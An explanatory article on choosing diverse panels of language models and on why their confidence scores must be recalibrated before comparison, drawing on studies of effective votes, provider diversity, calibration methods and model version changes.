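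Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. If one 32-member panel unanimously chooses the first label and another splits 16, 12 and 4, both return the same majority answer and are equally right, but the split panel estimates human opinion much more accurately. The squared differences between the panel's shares and the human shares add up to 0.26 for the unanimous panel and 0.016 for the split one. By the same measure, m annotators drawn at random would have an expected error of 0.54 ÷ m. On this item, the unanimous panel is therefore about as accurate as 2 annotators, and the split panel about as accurate as 33.

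The third row measures diversity, meaning how many different ways the models deviate from the human split. It is higher than the second row because it doesn't account for whether the deviations cancel out when the votes are averaged. Models can deviate in different ways and still pull the average away from human opinion.

The count for the spread of labels can also be lower than the count for right answers. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models counted as 1.68 effective votes on right and wrong answers and 1.49 annotators on the spread of labels.

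On all three language datasets, the 32 models were worth fewer effective votes than Kohli's nine. The formula implies an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49 for the 32, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine. Some of the increase may come from closely related models on the larger panel, which has four versions each of Kimi and GLM. Adding more models of the same kind would help little. If the models' average properties stayed the same, an unlimited number would match the spread of human labels as well as 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 annotators on the three datasets. The 32 already achieve at least 94% of that.

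### Replacing redundant strong models

Li, Yu and Li then scored every possible panel of five and of seven models on the four datasets, about 3.6 million panels per dataset. For both panel sizes on every dataset, some panels were more diverse and had higher majority-vote accuracy than the panel made up of the most accurate individual models.

The researchers found such a panel without a full search. They started with a panel of the most accurate models, replaced at most two members, and kept the most diverse panel whose vote was more accurate than the original panel's. Diversity rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. When the researchers chose the swaps for accuracy instead, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and diversity still rose by 11%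 to 41%.

On SNLI, for example, the seven most accurate models included three versions of Qwen and two of Gemini, and their vote was right on 85.9% of items. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro (ranked first) and Qwen3.8-max (fourth) with Claude Haiku 4.5 (30th) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (last) raised this to 87.0%. Weak models helped here, unlike in the tests of diversity alone, because the search accepted a swap only if it made the panel's vote more accurate.

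The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items. With thousands of candidate panels, some will look slightly better by luck, and a gain of 0.1 points is a single item in 1,000. When the researchers repeated the search on about 1,500 items per language dataset, with six of the models replaced, accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points, though diversity still rose by 24% to 48%.

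### One model per provider

A common rule of thumb is to take one model from each provider. In its favour, Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family on MedMCQA, against 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise risks, compared panels of three judges on 243 samples. The two most accurate panels each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while panels with two models from one provider ranked lower. But the sample is small, and replacing one provider's model with another's also changes the strength of the judge.

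Li, Yu and Li tested the rule more directly by comparing 2,000 random panels of nine models with 2,000 panels that had at most one model per provider. Median diversity was unchanged on MNLI and rose by only about 2% on SNLI and AlphaNLI. The comparison may understate the benefit, because a random panel of nine from this pool already includes models from about six of the ten providers on average. But Kohli's panel of one model per developer also had fewer effective votes than an average panel of its size.

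Provider names are an imperfect guide to which models make similar errors. In the tests by Marjanović and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models made errors much like those of DeepSeek-V4 and unlike those of Alibaba's Qwen3. The best panels in other studies also included more than one model from the same provider. Turkmen and colleagues' procedure picked two OpenAI models first on MedMCQA, and the improved SNLI panel contained two Claude models.

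One model per provider is a reasonable default for an operator with no test data, mainly because it prevents a panel of near-copies. Measured errors are a better guide when they are available. In Marjanović and colleagues' study, panels from a single family did best relative to their own best member. In most cases this meant that their accuracy fell least below that member's, and their overall accuracy was relatively low, so the result is not a reason to choose every model from one company.

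### The labelled data each rule needs

| Rule | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| One model per provider, or the largest models | Public descriptions of the models |
| The most accurate models | Each model's accuracy on questions with known answers |
| The most added information | Every model's answers to the same labelled questions (about 6,700 for MedMCQA and 8,000 for MMLU) |
| Swaps that raise the vote's accuracy | Every model's answers to the same labelled questions (1,000 per dataset) |
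| Swaps that raise diversity | The same, plus many human labels per question (50 to 100 or more) |

Public descriptions can mislead even about a model's speciality. Marjanović and colleagues tested two models adapted from Llama-3.1-8B for physics and chemistry, and the ordinary Llama did better in both subjects.

Turkmen and colleagues used thousands of labelled questions, partly to work out how to combine the models' answers. Their software records which label was right most often for each pattern of answers. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but 12 can produce 4,096, so many patterns are rare or missing in the labelled data. With all 12 models on MedMCQA, the error rate rose to 18.8%, higher than that of GPT-5-chat alone.

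Labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the panel will answer. Accuracy rankings seem to transfer well between question sets, since models ranked similarly on all the sets that Marjanović and colleagues used. Diversity rankings may transfer less well. When Li, Yu and Li split AlphaNLI in half and ranked panels of the same size by diversity on each half, the two rankings correlated at only 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 on MNLI.

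Kim recommends comparing models of similar accuracy on one set of questions, then testing the finished panel on a second set against the single model that did best on the first. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, but the second test would help identify a panel that did well on the first set by luck.

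## Why confidence scores from different models cannot be compared directly

Even carefully chosen members of a panel will sometimes disagree. Settling a disagreement by taking the answer with the highest confidence score works only if a score of 90% means roughly the same thing for every member.

Suppose model A always reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while model B always reports 75% and is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the four possible outcomes occur this often:

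| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| A wrong | 25.5% | 4.5% |

The choice between the models matters only on the 36% of questions where exactly one of them is right. The rule always picks A, which is right in 10.5 ÷ 36 = 29% of these cases. A coin toss would be right in 50% of them, and always picking B in 71%. Over all questions, the panel is right 70% of the time, compared with 85% for B alone.

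This can happen even when the scores are highly informative. Suppose A reports 96% when it is right and 92% when it is wrong, while B reports 80% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Each model's scores now perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Software that interpreted each model's scores on that model's own scale could be right on 95.5% of questions, failing only when both models are wrong. But A always has the higher score, so the panel is still right on only 70%.

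In this example, the software lacks each model's confidence scale, which is the relation between the model's scores and how often it is right. A scale applies only to one model and one way of obtaining the score.

### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-option questions, each with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess. This method works with any model, but different models may use the scale differently. How a model uses it depends partly on post-training, the tuning that makes the model follow instructions, which differs between companies.

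Models also tend to favour a few values. Nearly all the scores from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The request gave 25 as the number for a guess, which may have encouraged the lower cluster. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spread its scores over the whole range. When one model uses only a few values and another uses many, a difference of five points may be meaningful for one and not for the other.

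The second source is the probability that a model computes for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of two tokens scores 81% and an answer of six tokens scores 53%. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same name can be two tokens for one model and four for another.

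Software can remove the effect of answer length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives a typical probability per token, but this can change which model appears more confident. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, measured confidence both per token and over the whole answer on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Meta's Llama3.1-8B had higher confidence than the smaller Llama3.2-3B per token but lower confidence over the whole answer, presumably because it wrote longer answers.

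ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that post-training on human preferences also distorts token probabilities. Many companies restrict access to these probabilities, so an operator may have token scores for the open models on a panel and only stated scores for the commercial ones. Comparing the two kinds of score is unreliable even within one model. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) collected both from five small open models on the same MMLU-Pro questions. The stated scores averaged 25 to 60 points higher than the token scores, depending on the model.

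The third source is agreement among one model's repeated samples, measured as the share that give its most common answer. With ten samples, the score can only be a multiple of 10%. At the same temperature setting and accuracy, a model whose answers vary more gets lower scores, while a model that nearly always repeats itself scores close to 100% whether it is right or wrong. For open-ended questions, the score also depends on the rule for which differently worded answers count as the same, and a stricter rule lowers the score of a model that varies its wording.

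### How far current models differ

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked recent models to read values from images of charts and state their confidence. Each model gave 102 answers, based on 34 questions. A positive difference in the last column means overconfidence.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
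| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Grok-4.6 (xAI) | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost the same confidence scores, although Gemini made more than five times as many errors. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol, but its confidence scores were almost 9 points lower. If Fable 5 and Gemini disagreed about a chart, Gemini's answer would probably have the higher score even though Fable 5 was probably right.

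These differences do not carry over from one task to another. Sánchez also gave the models financial questions to answer from a folder of relevant documents. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 98.5%, slightly higher than on the charts, but its accuracy fell to 82.9%. All 123 of its scores were 90% or higher. Fable 5's average confidence was about 92% and its accuracy was 89.4%, so it went from underconfident to slightly overconfident. An operator who had tested GPT-5.6-sol only on the charts would have concluded that its scores needed no correction.

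The exact gaps on the document task are uncertain because it had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and a later review found that the grading software had rejected some correct answers and that two questions were faulty. The difference in accuracy between the two models could be due to chance, but GPT-5.6-sol's higher confidence clearly did not come with higher accuracy.

A larger study found a similar ordering of the models' confidence. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) asked five models with web search to judge 997 claims and rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Users had sent the claims to Lenz, a fact-checking company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper.

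| Model | Mean rating | Share of claims rated 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.48 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9.20 | 39% |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 9.08 | 37% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.95 | 29% |
| Fable 5 | 8.23 | 18% |

Since 10 is the maximum, Gemini's rating would be the highest or tied for highest on at least 69% of the claims, regardless of the other four models' ratings. The claims had no official answers, so the study cannot show whether this influence was justified. The figures for Fable 5 also include 142 ratings from Claude Opus 4.8, which was used when Fable 5 returned no usable answer.

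The models' confidence ratings agreed much less than their verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.77 for the verdicts and 0.44 for the ratings. Gemini never used the ratings from 2 to 7, but it gave 24 claims a 1, the rating for "completely uncertain". All 24 had a verdict of plain "True" or "False", which the models otherwise gave with high confidence. The 1 may therefore have stood for a probability of 100%. If so, software that took these ratings literally would have ignored some of Gemini's most confident answers.

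Confidence scales also change between versions of a model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the two were almost equally accurate, at 74.5% and 76.0%. Replacing a panel member with its successor can therefore invalidate rules based on the old model's scores. Across the 15 models tested, the error ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them, spatial reasoning and recalling exact words from well-known books.

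Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the better calibrated models in that test, with an error of 0.086, despite its overconfidence on Sánchez's charts. One test is not enough to label a model "overconfident" in general. For the small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 points on MMLU-Pro, where the models answered less than 30% of questions correctly. On easier tests, their stated scores were often about as well calibrated as their token scores, or better.

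A model's confidence scores can be badly inflated and still rank its own answers usefully. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine conjectures (10.3%). Even so, when a conjecture it resolved was paired with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

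*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of football forecasts, compares each model's confidence scores only with that model's other scores, because pooling them would mix different scales. The share of match results predicted correctly rose from 49.8% in the lowest-confidence group to 73.1% in the highest. An operator can use this kind of ranking to decide which of one model's forecasts to trust, but not whether to prefer that model's forecast to another's.

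### The same answer can get a different score

A model's scale also depends on how the software obtains the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect by keeping the answer fixed. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions:

1. A prompt asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right.
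2. The researchers kept the guess and recorded whether it was correct.
3. They placed the same guess after different texts and read off the probability the model gave to its tokens.

The guesses had an average token score of 15% when they followed the bare question and 73% when they followed the prompt that had produced them. The first figure was usually below the models' accuracy and the second was always above it, so the same answers looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the text before them. Most of the change came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess. Without it, a model would probably write a full sentence, so it gives a low probability to starting with a bare name.

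The surrounding text also changed the order of the scores. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one in 57% of pairs after the bare question, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and in 76% after the original prompt. Stretching or shifting the scores could not remove this difference, because it would leave their order unchanged. An operator who compares one model's probabilities after a bare question with another's after a detailed prompt is also comparing the prompts.

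Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the answer and on the prompt. Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers to TriviaQA questions and asked only for a probability. The stated probabilities averaged 11 points higher for the standard form of an answer than for an accepted alternative. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), new prompts reduced the calibration error of every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested on judging whether a text was faithful to its source.

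The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model gives a readable confidence score at all. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, Mistral-7B gave one for only 0.2% of its answers under one wording of a film-review task. Software that treated missing scores as zero would have almost excluded the model from the panel, regardless of its accuracy.

A panel has to choose between different answers to the same question, so it most needs confidence scores that depend on the answer itself. Kim and Kang found that models' stated confidence depended little on the answer. On average, the models scored the correct answer only 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer from another model. They scored the two equally in 46% of cases and scored the correct answer lower in 22%.

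*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) explains how a score can pass the usual tests despite this weakness. In a simulation, the researchers scored each answer by the difficulty of its question alone. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated, and right answers scored higher than wrong ones in 83% of pairs. But two conflicting answers to the same question always got the same score. Users can rely on such a score to decide which questions to check, but not to choose between conflicting answers from a panel. The researchers also tested ten real methods on 11 models, and most were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

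### One model, several languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models in English and 16 African languages, using professional translations of the same multiple-choice questions. In English, right answers had higher token scores than wrong ones in 82% of pairs. In the African languages, the figure was only 60%, and the average calibration error was 0.19 higher than in English.

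The effect also depended on the source of the score. Stated and token scores were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the calibration error was 0.56 for stated scores and 0.43 for token scores. An operator who tested only in English would not have learned that stated scores were the worse choice for the African languages.

Grimbly calculated the share of questions a model could answer in an African language if it withheld its least confident answers until its error rate was no higher than in English. The average was 7.6%. Lower accuracy explains about half of the shortfall, since even a perfect confidence ranking of the same answers would have let a model answer only 51%. Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples did no better. For the three models tested with both 10 and 40 samples, no level of agreement brought the error rate down to the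 English level.

Confidence may have ranked answers less well in African languages only because the questions were harder for the models. They were right about half as often as in English, and confidence also ranked answers poorly on the hardest English questions. Grimbly could not separate the effect of harder questions from that of models judging their own answers less well. In either case, a score that justifies trusting a panel member in English may not justify trusting it in Swahili.

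### When one model dominates the panel

Soiffer and colleagues ran into this problem while building a system that takes answers from several small models and calls a large one only when necessary. One way to pick an answer was to choose the one with the highest token score. The table shows the typical probability per token and the accuracy of four of their models on TriviaQA and SQuAD, which asks questions about a supplied passage.

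| Model | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA accuracy | SQuAD score | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 79% | 65.3% | 89% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 50.8% | 97% | 78.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74% | 51.0% | 86% | 69.8% |
| Gemma3-1B | 77% | 20.5% | 94% | 52.5% |

On TriviaQA, Google's Gemma3-1B was typically more confident than Llama3.2-3B, although it was right less than half as often. On SQuAD, it was more confident than Llama3.1-8B, which was almost 25 points more accurate. Soiffer and colleagues report that when the models' typical scores are not close, one model systematically dominates the choice of answers, and that the less accurate model is often the more confident one. They therefore adjusted the scores before comparing them.

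The table contains averages, and the researchers did not publish how often each model's answer won. A model with a slightly higher average can still lose many individual comparisons if its scores vary widely. The models are also small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current commercial models. Gemini's ratings of the fact-checking claims suggest that the problem persists.

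Choosing the answer with the best raw confidence score can still work. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested this rule on models that answer questions about images, using 24 panels, 34 ways of scoring confidence and 20 sets of questions. Without any calibration, panels could beat their best member, even when their models were quite different.

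But a score that worked for one panel or set of questions often made another panel worse than its best member. Asking for short answers increased the gains from token scores. Usually at least one score worked, but an operator without labelled questions would not know which one. Panels that included GLM 4.6V were especially difficult. They did acceptably with one type of score, obtained by asking a model whether its own answer is true, but only because selecting answers by that score happened to exclude GLM's.

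Three samples from one strong model were more dependable, and Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with them. Copies of one model automatically share a confidence scale, as long as the prompt and settings are the same. A mixed panel gives up this advantage in exchange for members with different knowledge.

### Pairs of people

Psychologists have studied the same rule in pairs of people. In an experiment that Bahrami and colleagues published in 2010, two people saw the same brief images and each judged which of two displays contained a faint target. When they disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision. The results fitted a model in which the two people communicate their confidence accurately and follow whoever is more confident. If s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person detects the target, the pair's ability is:

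pair = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

The pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker person's ability is more than about 41% of the stronger person's. For abilities of 1 and 0.8, the pair scores 1.27, but for abilities of 1 and 0.3, it scores 0.92. The formula also assumes that both people express confidence on the same scale. Participants could talk during the experiment, which gave them a chance to learn what the other meant by "fairly sure", and the benefit disappeared when they could not. When software compares two models' raw scores, there is no similar step for learning how each model's scale works.

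In 2012, Koriat paired people who had never interacted and took the more confident person's answer to each question. Even without conversation, this improved accuracy on questions that most people got right, but it lowered accuracy on questions that most people got wrong, because people who gave the popular wrong answer tended to be more confident than those who gave the right one. A misconception common in training text could have the same effect on a panel of models. Putting their scores on one scale would then not be enough, because the models that repeat the misconception might still be more confident.

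## Putting the models' confidence on one scale

Recalibration replaces each of a model's raw confidence scores with an estimate of how often the model is right when it gives that score. In the earlier example, model A's constant 95% becomes 70% and model B's constant 75% becomes 85%, matching the share of questions each model gets right. Software that picks the answer with the higher score then chooses B's whenever the two disagree, so the panel is right 85% of the time instead of 70%.

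Each model needs its own recalibration function, because these functions normally keep scores in the same order, and a single function for both models would leave A's 95% above B's 75%. The common methods differ mainly in how flexible the function is and how many labelled answers (those already marked right or wrong) are needed to fit it.

### Standardising the scores

The simplest correction needs no labelled answers. The software collects a model's scores on a batch of questions and calculates their mean and standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. It then converts each new score:

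standardised score = (score − model's mean) ÷ model's standard deviation

The result shows how unusual a score is for that model, which can be enough to identify the right answer when the models disagree. In the earlier variant where A reports 96% when right and 92% when wrong, and B reports 80% and 60%, A's scores become +0.65 when right and −1.53 when wrong, and B's become +0.42 and −2.38. Whenever exactly one model is right, it now has the higher score, so the panel reaches the maximum accuracy of 95.5%.

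But a standardised score contains no information about accuracy, so it can't be used as a probability. A score of 0 means that the model's confidence is at its own average, and answers with that score are right 85% of the time for B and 70% for A. If each model always reports the same confidence, the standard deviations are zero and the formula has no result. Software that treated every answer as average would have to choose between the models at random, and the panel would be right 77.5% of the time, less often than B alone.

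Soiffer and colleagues standardised the token scores of their small models in this way. Including a much weaker model still made their panels much worse, and the panels did not reliably outperform their best member. One likely reason is that an unusually confident answer from a weak model counts as much as one from a strong model.

### Functions that return probabilities

The other methods learn from labelled answers. Three of them use a formula, in which p is the raw score and σ converts log-odds back into a probability:

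- temperature scaling: σ(log(p/(1 − p)) ÷ T)
- Platt scaling: σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)
- beta calibration: σ(a × log p − b × log(1 − p) + c)

Software chooses the values of T, a, b and c that best fit the labelled answers. (This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls sampling.)

Temperature scaling fits only one value, T. A T of 3.5 turns A's 95% into 70%, and a T of 0.63 turns B's 75% into 85%. But no T can move a score across 50%, so the method fails on models that are confident and usually wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 open models on school science questions (ARC) and on TruthfulQA, using 200 labelled questions for each of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. In eight combinations, the best T was the largest the software could try. The table shows the expected calibration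 error for four of the 22.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Raw scores | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Platt scaling can move a score across 50% because b shifts every score up or down. With a = 1 and b = −4, a score of 95% becomes 26%. In Shen's tests, Platt scaling had a lower error than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 cases and a higher one in six. Recalibration can make scores slightly worse if they are already good, as in the last row of the table.

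Both formulas stretch or shrink high and low scores alike. A temperature of 2 lowers a score of 99% to 91%, but also raises a score of 10% to 25%. Beta calibration can adjust high and low scores differently, because a mostly affects low scores and b mostly affects high ones. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, it lowers 99% to 91% and leaves 10% almost unchanged. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that the other two methods are special cases of beta calibration. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling, and setting c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that beta calibration produces only certain shapes of curve, so badly distorted scores may need a method without a fixed formula.

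Isotonic regression is such a method. It assumes only that accuracy should not fall as the score rises. Suppose a model gives ten labelled answers at each of four scores:

| Raw score | Right answers out of ten | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 40% |
| 70% | 7 | 60% |
| 80% | 5 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |

Accuracy is lower at 80% confidence than at 70%, so isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives both their joint accuracy, 12 out of 20. The result can follow any rising curve, but it moves in steps, and a step can be based on very few answers. If a model gave its highest score to only three labelled answers and all three were right, the method would turn that score into 100%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) notes that isotonic regression has no built-in safeguard against such small groups.

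### Calibration without discrimination

Recalibration raises the accuracy of the panel of A and B to that of B alone, but no higher. B's score is now always higher, so the software never uses A's answer, even on the 10.5% of questions where only A is right. Recalibrating a model that always gives the same score improves its calibration, but the score still can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

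Real models can come close to this. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly in Shen's study, but when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence score only 50.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Platt scaling lowered the model's calibration error from 0.068 to 0.051 but left the 50.9% unchanged, because it kept the scores in the same order. Isotonic regression can even remove distinctions by merging confidence levels, and in Shen's tests it reduced them from an average of about 20 to about five.

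Fitting separate functions for different subjects can make confidence somewhat better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose A is right 90% of the time on law and 50% on medicine, B is right 85% of the time on both, and half the questions come from each subject. The fitted functions convert A's constant 95% confidence to 90% on law and 50% on medicine. The software then follows A on law and B on medicine, and the panel is right 87.5% of the time.

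### How many labelled answers it takes

In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) measured how the number of labels affects calibration. They used a version of Llama2-7B, tuned at Amazon to classify products, on 12 yes-or-no tasks. The model's raw scores had an average calibration error of 0.070, on a measure similar to ECE. The table shows the error after recalibration with randomly chosen labels. The more flexible method has a separate scale and shift for "yes" and "no".

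| Labels per task | Temperature scaling | More flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

With ten labels, both methods did worse than leaving the scores unchanged, though temperature scaling did less harm. From 20 labels on, the flexible method did better than temperature scaling.

Far fewer labels can be enough when the raw scores are very bad. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 13 models that estimated the probability that another model's answer was right. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the same task did harm in only 9% of cases. But in the main group of eight models, the raw estimates had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 for always reporting 50%, so almost any correction would have helped.

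Recalibration also depends on how many of the labelled answers are wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that 50 labelled answers were often enough for isotonic regression, but that easier tests needed more. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 82% of GSM8K problems and 35% of those in GSMHard, a harder version. A random sample of 50 answers would contain about 9 errors on GSM8K and 32 on GSMHard. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the sample would contain one or two errors, too few to show which scores go with errors. The strongest members of a panel may therefore be the hardest to recalibrate.

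One safeguard for small samples is to penalise large corrections. The software in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fits Platt scaling with a penalty that pulls the slope a towards 1 and the intercept b towards 0. With few labels, the scores stay close to their original values, and the correction can grow as more labels are added.

### Why a mixed panel needs many functions

All copies of a single model can share one function, but a mixed panel needs one for each member, and possibly one for each subject and language. Five models, ten subjects and four languages would require 200 functions, or 10,000 labelled answers at 50 per function. Because the models can all answer the same questions, the operator needs only 2,000 questions with known answers, but must still check all 10,000 answers.

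Reusing a function from another task would save most of this work, but the right correction can differ greatly between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 95% would stay at 95% on ARC's science questions and fall to 58% on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The models' typical stated confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the test, so the correction had to account for nearly all the difference in accuracy.

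Ma and colleagues measured how transferring isotonic functions between two models and two tests changes the calibration error. A negative number in the last three columns means the function reduced the error.

| Model and test | Raw error | Own function | Same model, other test | Other model, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | −0.110 | +0.189 | +0.458 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.558 | −0.209 | −0.527 |
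| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | −0.043 | +0.242 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.221 | −0.034 | −0.185 |

Every borrowed function helped on GSMHard, where both models were so overconfident that any large reduction made their scores more accurate. On GSM8K, functions from the harder test lowered the scores far too much. The worst result came from applying Qwen's function to Llama on the same test. Qwen's scores were nearly all close to 100%, so its function probably converted Llama's slightly lower scores to much lower ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) likewise found that functions transfer well between subjects when the scores are too high or too low by a similar amount in both.

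An operator cannot reliably check this condition without labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that labelled answers from one task and unlabelled scores from another cannot guarantee calibration on the second, because two tasks can produce identical scores but different accuracy. Knowing the model's accuracy on both tasks is still not enough, since its errors may fall on different scores. In their experiments, Platt functions from another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the right task.

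### When a provider updates a model

A function can also become outdated when a provider replaces the model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to review the same conference submissions. The share of 57 papers rated worth accepting was 44 percentage points higher with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 5.5. The two versions still ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 between two runs of the same version. On another set of about two dozen papers, Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted. The gap was 79 points, so describing the intended scale in the prompt did not get both versions to use it.

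These were ratings of papers, not confidence in answers, but confidence scales can also shift between versions, as they did between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If an update leaves the ranking mostly unchanged, new labels can correct the scale. This work recurs often, though, since Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, and anyone running a panel of five models has several such release schedules to follow.

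*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. The operator can then compare calibration before and after the change, and go back to the old version if reliability has dropped and the provider still offers it.

### Avoiding a separate function for each model

ReConcile, an early system for mixed panels, used a fixed table instead. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude 2 answer a question, state their confidence and discuss their answers for up to three rounds. The system then converted each stated confidence into a voting weight:

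| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.8 |
| 80% to 89% | 0.5 |
| Above 60% and below 80% | 0.3 |
| 60% or less | 0.1 |

The researchers used a table to convert confidence scores into weights, because fitting a function would have required many labelled examples. The table spreads out scores that cluster near the top. Two models at 75% confidence would outvote one at 100% by 1.5 to 1 with raw scores, but lose by 0.6 to 1 with the table's weights.

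The same table applies to every model, so it cannot correct differences between them. In the A and B example, it gives A's 95% a weight of 0.8 and B's 75% a weight of 0.3, which increases the less accurate model's advantage. The measured benefit was small. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, accuracy was 76% with a majority vote, 78% with raw confidence as the weight and 79% with the table. On GSM8K, the figures were 83%, 84% and 85%. Each test had only 100 questions, and the researchers chose this table after comparing several, so the gain over raw confidence could be due to chance.

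Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, avoid both labels and tables by having every model score every answer:

1. Each model writes an answer.
2. If most of the models agree, the system returns their answer.
3. Otherwise, each model calculates the average log-probability per token that it would give to each answer, including those it did not write.
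4. The system averages these scores over the models and returns the answer with the highest average.

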